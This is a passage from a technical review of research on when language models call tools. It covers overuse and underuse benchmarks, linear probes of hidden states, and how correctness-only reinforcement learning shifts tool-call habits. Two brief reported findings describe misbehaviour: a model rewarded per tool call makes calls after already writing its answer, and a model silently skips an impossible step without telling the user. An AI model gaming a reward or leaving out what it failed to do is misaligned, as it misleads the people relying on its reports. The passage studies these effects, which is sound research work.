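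Models mostly called the tool more often when they needed it, so their choices aren't random. The exception is Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic, which used the calculator more on problems it could already solve. The choices are still poor, though. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, a model that never called a tool would have had a lower mismatch rate than the real one. It would not necessarily have answered more questions correctly, because the mismatch rate counts a missed call and an unnecessary one as equally bad. Cheng and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity often contains a usable signal of whether it needs the tool, but its calls don't match that signal.

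The overuse figures are more reliable than the underuse figures, because the ten-out-of-ten rule counts some sensible direct answers as missed calls. Llama-3.2-3B missed a "needed" call on 39.0% of arithmetic problems, and some of those misses were probably sensible direct answers.

### Tools that can't help

A call to an irrelevant tool is wasted whether or not the model already knows the answer. Zeng and colleagues measured these calls with part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. In that part, none of the available tools suits the user's request, so the model should respond in ordinary text. On average, the leading models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time and the open models 62.5%. The leading models therefore made a pointless call on about one request in five, and the open models on about three in eight.

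This test is harder when the tools are more closely related to the request. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) point out in *When2Call* that BFCL's mismatches are often obvious, like asking a customer-service model about the weather. They wrote subtler mismatches, such as asking for a student's grades when the tool only retrieves student records.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* that models are more likely to call an irrelevant tool when the request supplies the inputs it takes. In one of their examples, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks sales for the Nintendo Switch. The tool can't answer the question, but it takes a game title and a region, and the user has supplied both. On 5,050 cases built this way, five open models of 4 to 14 billion weights called the tool between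 10.5% and 41.9% of the time. The rate never exceeded 0.16% when the researchers paired requests with tools at random, and it reached 90.4% when they gave the tools up to four more inputs that the request could fill.

They also checked that the matching inputs were the cause. Replacing one input with something the user hadn't mentioned cut the calls by 58% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for Watt-Tool-8B, a model trained for tool use. The tool was equally useless before and after the change, so these models seem to respond largely to whether they can fill in a tool's inputs.

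A related mistake is to call a tool that isn't there. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, used BFCL conversations of several turns, 200 of each type. In one type the benchmark hides a needed function for a turn, so the model should say it can't do what the user asked. In another the user leaves out a detail, so the model should ask for it. The researchers looked for any turn in which it did so:

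| Model | Refused when the function was missing | Asked when a detail was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.5% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.5% | 85.0% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 17.0% | 8.5% |

xLAM-2-70b is an open model trained specifically to call tools, and BFCL's own scoring passed it on about three-quarters of both types. The benchmark supplies the missing piece on the next turn and then checks the final state, so it can overlook what the model did in between. In one conversation that Zhao and colleagues describe, the smaller xLAM-2-8b tried to place a stock order with a function it didn't have. When the function came back, it placed the order again, creating a duplicate.

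Some models skipped an impossible step without refusing or inventing a call. The researchers detected refusals by their wording, so these responses counted as missing refusals. For example, Qwen3-8B was asked to refuel a car and start the engine, but it had no refuelling function. It started the engine and said nothing about the fuel.

### Newer models

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gives the strongest evidence against widespread overuse of tools. Its 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool on 750 of them, and on the other 250 it has the same tools but should answer directly. Seventeen of 19 models, including Grok-4.3, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made needless calls on at most 1.61% of the direct questions. The other two, both Llama-3.1 models, did so on 77.7% and 98.4%. Underuse was more common. The 19 models skipped between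 11.8% and 28.5% of the calls they needed, and Grok-4.3 skipped the fewest.

Qwen2.5-7B made no needless calls in Soni's test, yet in the GSM8K survey it averaged 1.03 calls on each problem it could usually solve alone. At least two differences between the tests could explain this. Soni's prompt tells the model when to call a tool and when to answer directly, and the tools look up professional records that are irrelevant to the direct questions. In the GSM8K survey, the prompt and tool do much less to discourage needless calls, since a Python interpreter can be used on any arithmetic problem. Soni's figures for skipped calls may also overstate how much skipping a call hurts accuracy in everyday use, because the tools are designed to return values that contradict what a model is likely to remember, so answering from memory fails.

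When models have a relevant tool and no such prompt, they vary widely in how often they use it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, six open models used a calculator on between 5% and 97% of the GSM-Hard problems. On the 500 entity descriptions, Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion weights, never searched and scored 0.70, but searching every time would have raised its score to 0.83. Llama-3.2-3B searched for all of them. In a public preview, an interim version of *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a small Tamil-first model, called a tool on 176 of 209 opening messages, including a Wikipedia search for "hi", though most of the 209 needed no tool.

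A model can call tools at a sensible rate and still choose badly when to call them. On the entity descriptions, for example, GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as the ideal chooser, but searching did not improve its results. It searched for some entities that its output had indicated it could describe without help, and did not search for others whose descriptions a search would have improved.

Few of these tests include the strongest models of late 2026. The closest figure is the effective interaction rate that Liu, Tan and colleagues measured on long tasks, where about 18% of GPT-6 Astra's calls did not count as effective. Some of those calls may have been reasonable exploration, so the share that was wasted is probably lower.

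## Do models already know when they need help?

A model that calls tools at the wrong times may have no internal information about which questions it will get wrong, or it may have that information and fail to act on it. Training has to create the information in the first case and connect it to the decision to call a tool in the second.

Asking a model whether it needs a tool works badly. Cheng and colleagues had four models answer yes or no to this question before solving each arithmetic problem. The answers had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.07 to 0.23 with the models' actual need, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every question. Asking also changed whether Qwen3-8B called a tool on 49% of the arithmetic problems. Researchers have therefore turned to the models' internal activity.

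### How a linear probe works

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In Qwen3-4B each list has 2,560 numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

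Here the h's are the hidden state, and the probe learns the w's and b. To build a probe for tool need, researchers record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written anything. They label the prompt 1 if the model fails without a tool and 0 if it succeeds, then adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's scores fit the labels. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses the same method with different labels to flag incorrect tool calls. A weighted sum is too simple to solve the questions, so a probe that works on new prompts must be using information already present in the hidden state.

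The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen question that needs a tool gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Suppose three questions that need a tool score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that don't score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs, five are in the right order (only 0.4 against 0.6 is wrong), so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

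### A probe that starts the model's reply

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduced the When2Tool benchmark to test whether models know when they need a tool. Each of its 18 environments has its own tools and a mix of easy, medium and hard tasks. Some environments vary the size of a calculation, from 20 + 20 up to products of twelve-digit numbers. Others test knowledge, from the year of the first Moon landing to the year of the fictional "Accord of Velmorath". The rest test whether a model can follow a procedure, such as tracing a program by hand. Without tools, six models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights solved on average 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

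The researchers trained a probe for each model on 900 tasks from the 15 environments that don't chain several steps together, and tested it on 2,250 others. The AUROC was 0.89 for the smallest model and 0.93 to 0.96 for the rest. With only 90 training tasks, it was still at least 0.81.

Their method for using the signal, Probe&Prefill, leaves the model's weights alone:

1. The model processes the prompt as usual, and the program copies its hidden states at the last token.
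2. The probe turns them into a score, which takes under a millisecond, and the program compares the score with a threshold.
3. The program writes the first sentence of the reply. Below the threshold it is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Above it, it is "I need to use a tool for this question."
4. The model continues from there, and can still go against the sentence.

With the probe's threshold at 0.5, calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points. The best prompt with a similar loss of accuracy cut calls by only 6%. A prompt to use tools sparingly saved about as many calls as the probe but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. When told to reason about whether they needed a tool, the two Llama models almost stopped calling tools, and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the smaller one and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the larger.

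The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy: default → Probe&Prefill | Tool calls: default → Probe&Prefill | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 88.2% → 88.3% | 2,709 → 2,128 | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 89.2% → 88.5% | 2,118 → 1,309 | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 93.7% → 92.4% | 2,211 → 1,227 | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 94.1% → 90.1% | 2,404 → 1,155 | −52% |
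| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 79.5% → 69.7% | 3,708 → 2,381 | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 83.1% → 88.3% | 4,377 → 2,871 | −34% |

The Llama results probably have little to do with the probe. The opening sentence had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 should send far more questions to a direct answer, but it changed the model's accuracy by less than a point and its calls by 6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was already down to 69.2% at a threshold of 0.1, the setting most favourable to tools, so the added sentence seems to have caused most of the loss. The four Qwen models are a better test, and they made 39% fewer calls on average and lost 1.5 points of accuracy.

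Another experiment on Qwen3-4B kept the opening sentences but replaced the probe with other signals. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with the probability the model gave to "no" when asked whether it could solve the task alone, and 85.6% with its probability of starting a tool call. The hidden states therefore contained information about the need for tools that the model's outputs expressed less well.

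### From recognising need to making a call

For each of their models, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool (by their ten-out-of-ten rule) and another to predict whether it would call one. They trained both probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question, then scored them by MCC on held-out questions.

It was easy almost everywhere to predict whether a model would call a tool. Whether it needed one was easy to predict for arithmetic but harder for TruthfulQA. In Llama-3.1-70B, which they tested to see whether model size mattered, the need probe reached an MCC of 0.4 at 86% of the positions they tried on arithmetic but only 40% on TruthfulQA. They suggest that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in the problem itself, since 867 * 671 looks harder than 21 + 59, while the wording of a factual question gives little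 indication of whether a model knows the answer.

They then compared the two probes' weights. A probe's weights define a direction, and moving the hidden state that way raises the probe's score. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In some middle layers of the Qwen models, the need and call directions partly agreed on arithmetic. In the late layers at the last token, where the model's next output is determined, they were almost at right angles. In the last layer of the 70-billion-weight model, the similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

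The right angle is weaker evidence than it looks. Any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions will be almost at right angles, and a probe with thousands of weights and fewer than 3,000 training questions can fit its labels in many ways, so two probes for the same property might also point in different directions. The steering experiment is more convincing because it shows that the call direction affects what the model does. Pushing the hidden state of Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B along that direction corrected at least 94% of wrong choices on arithmetic and between 66% and 99% on TruthfulQA. The researchers ran no such test on the need direction, so the evidence for it is only correlational.

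To find where the errors arose, they compared the model's real need on each question with the need probe's verdict and the model's action. For both models they examined this way, the most common error by far was a correct verdict followed by the wrong action, which they call a knowing-doing gap. Many of these errors weren't borderline cases, since the probe's score was close to 0 or 1.

Their last experiment tested how good the probe's verdicts were. On held-out questions, a program forced a tool call whenever the probe indicated need and blocked one whenever it didn't, so any remaining mismatch was the probe's error. The middle column below shows what a model would get if it never called tools, calculated from the share of all questions on which it needed one.

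| Model and questions | Mismatch: model's own choices | Mismatch: never calling | Mismatch: following the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 41% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 26% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 28% | 15.9% |

Following the probe's predictions beat the models' own choices every time. But for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the probe was still wrong on about one question in five, and never calling a tool would have been wrong on about one in four. So for factual questions, part of the problem is that the signal itself is unreliable. The error-tracing probably understates this, because it seems to include questions the probe was trained on.

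### Need, usefulness and affordability

Even a perfect signal that a model needs help would not show whether a tool would help, or whether it would help enough to justify the call. *To Call or Not to Call* studies all three questions, using small neural networks trained on the final hidden state of six open models with 3 to 120 billion weights.

Whether a model needed a tool was much harder to predict here than in When2Tool. On three sets of web-search questions, AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.88. For descriptions of the 500 entities, it was 0.80 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.55 for Mistral Small 3.1, and for questions based on real ChatGPT conversations it never passed 0.67. When2Tool's hard factual questions are about invented things, which may look unfamiliar to any model, a clue that real questions don't offer. The researchers used only the final layer, so searching other layers too might improve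 the predictions.

Usefulness was even harder to predict. Adding a description of the tool to the estimator's input lowered the AUROC in 11 of 18 combinations of model and question set, although it should have helped.

On GSM-Hard, Mistral Small 3.1 used the calculator on 5% of problems, and its accuracy was 51%. When the need estimator decided instead, calculator use rose to 43% of problems and accuracy fell to 43%. Like Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral used the calculator badly on the problems it needed help with.

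For affordability, the researchers limited the number of calls and used them on the questions with the highest predicted need. With searches for 40% of the entities, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 0.78, against 0.74 when they kept only its own earliest calls. That baseline is weak because the model wanted to search for 95% of the entities, so its earliest calls were little more than the first questions in the list. I estimate from its scores with and without search that picking entities at random would also give about 0.74. The estimator, unlike the model, could also rank all the questions before any searches were made. Still, four points is a real gain for the same number of searches.

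Models did poorly at managing a budget themselves. Most overspent even when they were told the price of a call, the total budget and how many calls they had left. None kept their use under control when they had to use the price and the calls made so far to work out how many were left.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A probe can predict a model's mistakes without detecting anything specific to that model. Most small models get long multiplications wrong, so a probe that only recognized long multiplications would do well on arithmetic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sensibly proposes training a second classifier on plain features of the question, such as its length, subject and keywords, and crediting the hidden state only with what it adds to that classifier's predictions.

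Tests of this kind have often had discouraging results. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) trained probes to predict which questions a model would fail. The probes scored between 0.58 and 0.72, while the average failure rate of five other models on the same question scored between 0.86 and 0.93. The probes therefore mostly detected how hard the question was for models in general. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a different choice, which tool a request needs, and found that a separate program given only the text of the request predicted it about as well as the model's hidden state did.

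When2Tool partly checks whether its probe detects more than task difficulty. It trains a second probe for Qwen3-4B only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, this probe gives 82.2% accuracy, against 84.8% for the probe trained on the model's own record. The probe trained only on difficulty therefore does nearly as well. The paper says it hasn't shown that its main probe is independent of surface cues.

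There is some evidence that models' hidden states hold information that the question's wording can't explain. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models judged whether an ant ended up on a stated square after a series of moves. The wrong squares were chosen so that the stated square alone didn't reveal the answer. On short paths, a probe of the hidden states scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, so the hidden states held somewhat more information than the output expressed. On paths too long for the model to follow, both scored close to chance.

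A probe can save tool calls even if it predicts failure from how a question looks rather than from the model's self-knowledge, but it may then fail on questions that look different. The When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.95 on its own benchmark but averaged 0.74 on six sets of factual questions, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Probes trained directly on those sets averaged only 0.77, though each had at most 250 training examples. Training on another domain's labels therefore explains little of the drop, which fits the weaker signal that Cheng and colleagues found for facts.

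### Forming a signal and acting on it

Where the signal is strong, as in arithmetic, training mainly needs to make the model's calls follow it. Showing the model good choices may not be enough. When2Tool fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples built from the model's own record, with direct answers to tasks it could solve alone and tool calls for the rest. Accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.0%, but so did calls per task, from 0.94 to 1.00. A lighter form of fine-tuning left calls per task at 0.94. The paper cautions that other training objectives might work better.

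For factual questions, training also has to improve the signal of when the model needs help. One way is to learn an estimate of the model's competence as the model trains, as the critic in Kumar and colleagues' CARL does. Like labels for when the model needs a tool, a probe trained only once can go out of date, because training can also change the hidden states it depends on.

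## Why does rewarding only correct answers distort tool use?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in its higher-scoring attempts, but if the reward depends only on the final answer, the score doesn't reflect whether a tool call was needed. This has multiplied tool calls in some training runs and almost eliminated them in others.

### The push on one question

Suppose a model calls a calculator on a question with probability p. It answers correctly with probability C when it calls and D when it doesn't, so its average reward is

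pC + (1 − p)D

Training can't set p directly. It adjusts weights that determine a score z, and the σ function from the linear probes turns that score into a probability, p = σ(z). A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and raising p adds to the average reward in proportion to C − D. So

slope of the average reward with respect to z = p(1 − p)(C − D)

Training moves z up when the slope is positive and down when it is negative. If p is 0.5 and the calculator raises accuracy on 347 × 28 from 30% to 90%, the slope is 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15. On the easier question from earlier, where a tool raised accuracy only from 95% to 97%, the slope is 0.005, so training still makes calls more likely. With C and D fixed and no penalty for calls, p keeps rising towards 1. If the tool makes answers even slightly worse, p falls towards 0.

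The factor p(1 − p) makes a strong habit slow to reverse, because a model learns little about an option it rarely tries. A model that calls a tool 1% of the time will make no calls in 85% of groups of 16 attempts, and in those groups GRPO has no tool-using attempt to compare with the direct answers.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for complete attempts in *PRIOR*. They assume an idealised training rule that makes each attempt more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference. The call probability p then changes at the rate p(1 − p)(C − D). They note that GRPO doesn't follow this idealised rule exactly.

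The equations also imply a final value for p, the probability of calling the tool. Training eliminates wrong attempts and keeps correct ones in their original proportions, so p ends up equal to the share of initially correct attempts that used a tool. For 347 × 28, with p starting at 0.5, that is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75%. It doesn't reach 100% because direct answers also become more accurate, which closes the gap between C and D. For 2 + 2, if half the correct attempts used a calculator before training, half still will afterwards.

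### Mathematics models that call more and more

After each tool result, the model chooses again whether to make another call or answer. Zeng and colleagues tracked these choices in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. They followed ReTool's recipe, fine-tuning the models on examples and then using reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, with a reward only for correct answers and a limit of 16 calls per attempt. On AIME problems held out to check progress, the 7-billion-weight model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. The smallest model's calls rose fastest.

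To judge how many calls were reasonable, the researchers sampled 1,024 attempts per problem from each fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. For each problem, they took the largest number of calls the model needed to reach a correct answer, then used the average across problems as an upper limit. All three models exceeded their limits after reinforcement learning. But the limits reflect what the models could do before that training, and a model that has since learned to solve harder problems may have good reason to make more calls.

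The models did learn to solve harder problems. The table gives accuracy with the interpreter available, and calls per problem in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
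| Qwen2.5-32B, trained | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |

Calls rose most where accuracy had the most room to improve, which fits the formula. The 7-billion-parameter model also made more calls on GSM8K, where most of its calls were probably unnecessary by the end of training. The larger model halved its calls there while more than doubling them on AIME, so a reward for correct answers can produce some selectivity, at least between school arithmetic and olympiad-style problems. Zeng and colleagues attribute the excess calls to the reward and then test one that penalizes each call.

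### Vision models that stop calling

In several experiments with vision models, which answer questions about images, rewarding only correct answers has reduced tool use instead. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started from Mini-o3, a 7-billion-weight model that had already learned to zoom in on parts of an image. They trained it on 1,200 questions about the positions and orientations of objects in photographs, then tested it on 5,250 multiple-choice questions of this kind. The model used the zoom tool in about 20% of attempts early in training and about 2% after 80 updates. Its accuracy rose from 54.5% before training to 59.2%.

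Zooming makes an attempt longer, so the model might have stopped zooming to avoid the length limit. To guard against this, the researchers had excluded attempts that ran out of turns from the calculation instead of counting them as failures. Tool use still collapsed, and it collapsed again with a larger training set of 6,000 questions.

They then tried to reverse the collapse by paying a bonus for each correct answer that used the tool. If the bonus is b, the training pressure toward using the tool depends on (1 + b)C − D instead of C − D. With a bonus of 0.2, using a tool that lowers accuracy from 65% to 60% still earns a higher average reward, 0.72 instead of 0.65. The model ended up using the zoom tool in every attempt, and its accuracy was 59.9%, barely higher than without the bonus.

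| Training | Attempts that used the tool, early → late | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
| Tool banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Correct answers, plus a term favouring varied output | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| Varied output, tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

Kim and colleagues interpret early tool use as scaffolding that helps the model learn, even though it later answers without zooming. The best evidence for this is that the term favouring varied output helped only when the tool was available. The comparison between the first and third rows is much weaker evidence, because two training runs can easily differ by a point by chance. Kim and colleagues found the same ordering on questions about medical images, using a different model and a wider set of tools. Accuracy there was 46.3% with the plain reward,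 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with varied output.

A bonus for tool calls can also reward calls that don't affect the answer. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model trained with such a bonus often wrote its answer before using the tools.

### What the tool repairs and what it breaks

A tool can help a model answer some questions and cause it to miss others, and overall accuracy combines the two effects. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated them by testing each model with and without its zoom tool at 21 points during training. They call it a call gain when the model misses a question without the tool but gets it right after calling the tool, and a call harm when the reverse happens. Answers can also change when the tool is available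 but the model doesn't call it. They count these changes separately as schema gain and schema harm, named after the tool's description in the prompt.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without access to a tool. With access, it corrects ten of its wrong answers, eight by calling the tool and two without calling it. It also gets eight questions wrong that it had answered correctly, five when it calls the tool and three when it doesn't. The number of correct answers rises by only two, to 62, although access to the tool changed 18 results.

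The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no previous training with the zoom tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had some. Their reward depended only on the final answer. Harm fell steadily in both models during training, while call gain levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and declined in Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of the improvement had little to do with tools. The researchers repeated the training without the tool, and the resulting models ended within a percentage point of the tool-trained models when both were tested without tools.

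That improvement weakens the incentive to call the tool. Before training, the zoom tool raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 53.0% to 61.2%. As training made the model better at reading images without the tool, D caught up with C and the model had less to gain from a call.

After training, the model still failed to call the tool on some questions that needed it. Ma and colleagues looked at questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool both before and after training. With the tool available, the trained model still got 370 of them wrong, and it hadn't called the tool in 271 of those cases. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. In the 99 cases where it did call the tool, it zoomed in on the wrong region 52 times and found the right region but still answered incorrectly 37 times.

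A correctness reward gives the least training signal on these questions. If the model fails both with and without the tool, C and D are both close to zero, so the reward barely encourages calling, even where a well-chosen call would have found the answer.

### When good calls share the blame

GRPO credits every token in an attempt equally, so a successful tool call is penalized if the model makes a mistake later. The formula leaves this out because it treats the decision to call as if training could credit it separately. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when these penalties outweigh the rewards.

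The paper studies a version of GRPO for attempts with several turns, which counts an attempt's reward once for each turn. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question. Two are correct, and each has two turns and 40 tokens of tool calls. The other two are wrong, and each has four turns and 120 tokens of tool calls. Each token in the correct attempts gets an advantage of +1.41, and each token in the wrong ones gets −0.71. The advantages of the tool tokens add up to 80 × 1.41 − 240 × 0.71, or about −57, so the training step discourages these calls overall even though half the attempts succeeded. This happens in any group with both correct and wrong attempts if the wrong ones have more tool tokens per turn, as they do here (30 against 20).

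A model tends to call a tool again after a call fails, so unsuccessful attempts are longer. Longer attempts have more influence on the update because this version of GRPO averages over tokens. In a run with Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics, the total credit on tool tokens was negative in most batches. Weighting by length alone turned it from positive to negative in 73.6% of them.

However, the share of attempts with a tool call stayed broadly stable, while the share of calls that ran successfully fell. The model's accuracy rose at first and then dropped below that of a model trained without tools. The negative credit seems to have affected how well the model wrote its calls more than how often it made them, though the timing alone doesn't prove causation.

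The paper's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts. It raises the credit on tool tokens whenever their average credit for a question is negative. It compares the average rewards of tool-using and direct attempts at the same question, and shifts credit towards the better option at the point where the model chooses between them. It also retrains the model on tool calls from earlier successful attempts. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 39.9% to 43.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

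TACA's comparison between tool-using and direct attempts roughly estimates C − D for each question, which a selective model needs. But the first part protects needless calls as readily as useful ones, and about 87% of the 1.5-billion-weight model's correct attempts during training used a tool. So the model may have become more accurate by making better calls, without becoming more selective.

### The habits a model starts with

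Zeng and colleagues' models made more tool calls as they trained with ReTool's recipe. In TACA's experiment with ReTool, Qwen2.5-1.5B increasingly answered without tools. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the smaller model started out very bad at using tools. Prompting it to use them before any training cut its average accuracy from 21.0% to 5.5%.

When Dong and colleagues rewarded their 7-billion-weight vision model only for correct answers, it often skipped its tools and guessed. They then tried training in two stages. The first rewarded the tool work itself, such as zooming in on the right object or turning a rotated page upright, and the second rewarded only the final answer. During the second stage, the model typically called tools more often as training went on. On documents that the researchers had rotated or flipped, it scored 77.3%, compared with 62.6% for the model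 rewarded only for correct answers. The gap was small or absent on some other tests, such as questions about tables.

Hu and colleagues varied the examples that a model sees before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each with a zoom tool and a code interpreter, on 2,000 examples per copy. Each set had the same 500 examples without tools, plus 1,500 with them. The tool-using examples contained different numbers of calls in the three sets, named Low, Medium and High. Total lengths were similar, so more calls left less room for reasoning before each one. All three copies then had the same 32 updates of GRPO on 16,384 questions, with a reward only for correct answers. The researchers tested them on 6,431 other questions about images, charts and mathematics.

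| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per tool-using example | 1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| Average reasoning before each call, in tokens | 623 | 302 | 161 |
| Questions with a tool call, before → after reinforcement learning | 67.7% → 75.0% | 58.5% → 20.8% | 50.6% → 5.4% |
| Accuracy with tools available | 59.3% → 67.7% | 47.4% → 67.7% | 43.5% → 66.2% |
| Accuracy with tools switched off | 59.7% → 67.7% | 62.1% → 70.6% | 63.5% → 68.9% |

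The model trained on the most tool calls almost stopped making them during reinforcement learning. Beforehand, its accuracy was 20 points lower with tools available, so the reward favoured attempts without them. For the Low model, tools made almost no difference to accuracy, and its call rate rose slightly. It wasn't selective either, and after training it called a tool on three-quarters of the questions and scored the same as it did with tools switched off. The Medium model with its tools switched off had the highest accuracy in the table.

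Hu and colleagues suspected that the High examples taught the model to call tools without the reasoning that makes the calls useful. To test this, they kept only the 320 of 2,000 High examples with the most reasoning per call, and repeated them to keep the amount of training similar. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on this subset scored 69.8%, compared with 66.2% for the model trained on the full set. Over three training runs each, the averages were 69.6% and 67.5%. Access to tools raised the new model's score by 1.2 points, whereas it had lowered the original model's by 2.7.

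Part of the gain came from the mix of examples that the filter selected. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, numbers of calls and lengths scored 68.4%, which leaves 1.4 points for the reasoning itself. That is a small difference, since accuracy for the full High set varied by about a point between runs. In another test, deleting about half of the reasoning before each call lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 65.9%, which also suggests that the reasoning matters.

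The filter mostly improved how the model used its tools. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge samples of the models' calls. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, the filtered model used the result of its code correctly 71.3% of the time, against 41.9% for the original. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the original model's first call justified more often on MathVista (62.5% against 46.9%), but the filtered model's more often on WeMath, another mathematics test (43.8% against 18.2%). The percentages for first calls suggest samples of only about 30 attempts per model, so they are weak evidence of whether the filtered model had learned when to call a tool.

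In a run with 64 updates, the original model's call rate fell from 59.8% to 0.1%. The filtered model's rate fell from 58.5% to 2.9% by the sixteenth update, then rose to 19.1% by the end. One explanation is that the filtered model first made fewer calls because they hurt its accuracy, then made more once it could use them well, as the formula predicts when C − D changes sign.

### One habit for many questions

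The formula describes a single question, but a model uses the same weights for every question. An update that makes a tool call more likely on one question will usually make it more likely on others that look similar. In the extreme case, the model has one call probability for all questions, and the update to it depends on the average gap between C and D.

Suppose a tool raises accuracy by 40 points on hard questions and lowers it by five points on easy ones. If 20 questions in every 100 are hard, calling the tool every time raises average accuracy by 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, and training pushes the model towards always calling. With the same tool and reward but only 10 hard questions in every 100, calling every time lowers average accuracy by half a point, and training pushes the model towards never calling.

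| Hard questions per 100 | Habit that training favours | Extra correct answers per 100, compared with never calling | Extra correct answers if the model called only on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Always call | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | Never call | 0 | 4 |

Either habit can raise the average reward while the model is still wrong about when to call. To become selective, the model must recognise which questions are hard for it and base its calls on that, so that updates from hard questions don't also change its behaviour on easy ones. Models can do this to some extent. Zeng and colleagues' largest model, for example, called less on GSM8K and more on AIME. But the problems in those two benchmarks look very different from each other, and on factual questions the probes found a much weaker signal of whether a tool was needed.

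Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to skip a harmless tool call, even if it can tell every question apart. On 2 + 2, it earns the same reward with or without the call, so whether it makes one depends on the habit it learned from other questions.

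## Can a model learn from examples when to skip a tool?

If the reward depends only on the answer, correct attempts at 2 + 2 earn the same reward with or without a calculator, so they don't teach the model whether to use one. A researcher can still train the model to imitate an attempt that skips the calculator. The hard part is deciding which questions should have examples that include a tool call.

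### A filter based on prediction loss

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early way to do this automatically. GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, suggested places in ordinary web pages where a call to a calculator, calendar, Wikipedia search, translator or question-answering system might help. A program ran each call, and the researchers kept it only if the result made the following text easier for GPT-J to predict.

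They measured this with the model's prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the real next tokens a low probability:

loss = −(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w₅ log p₅)

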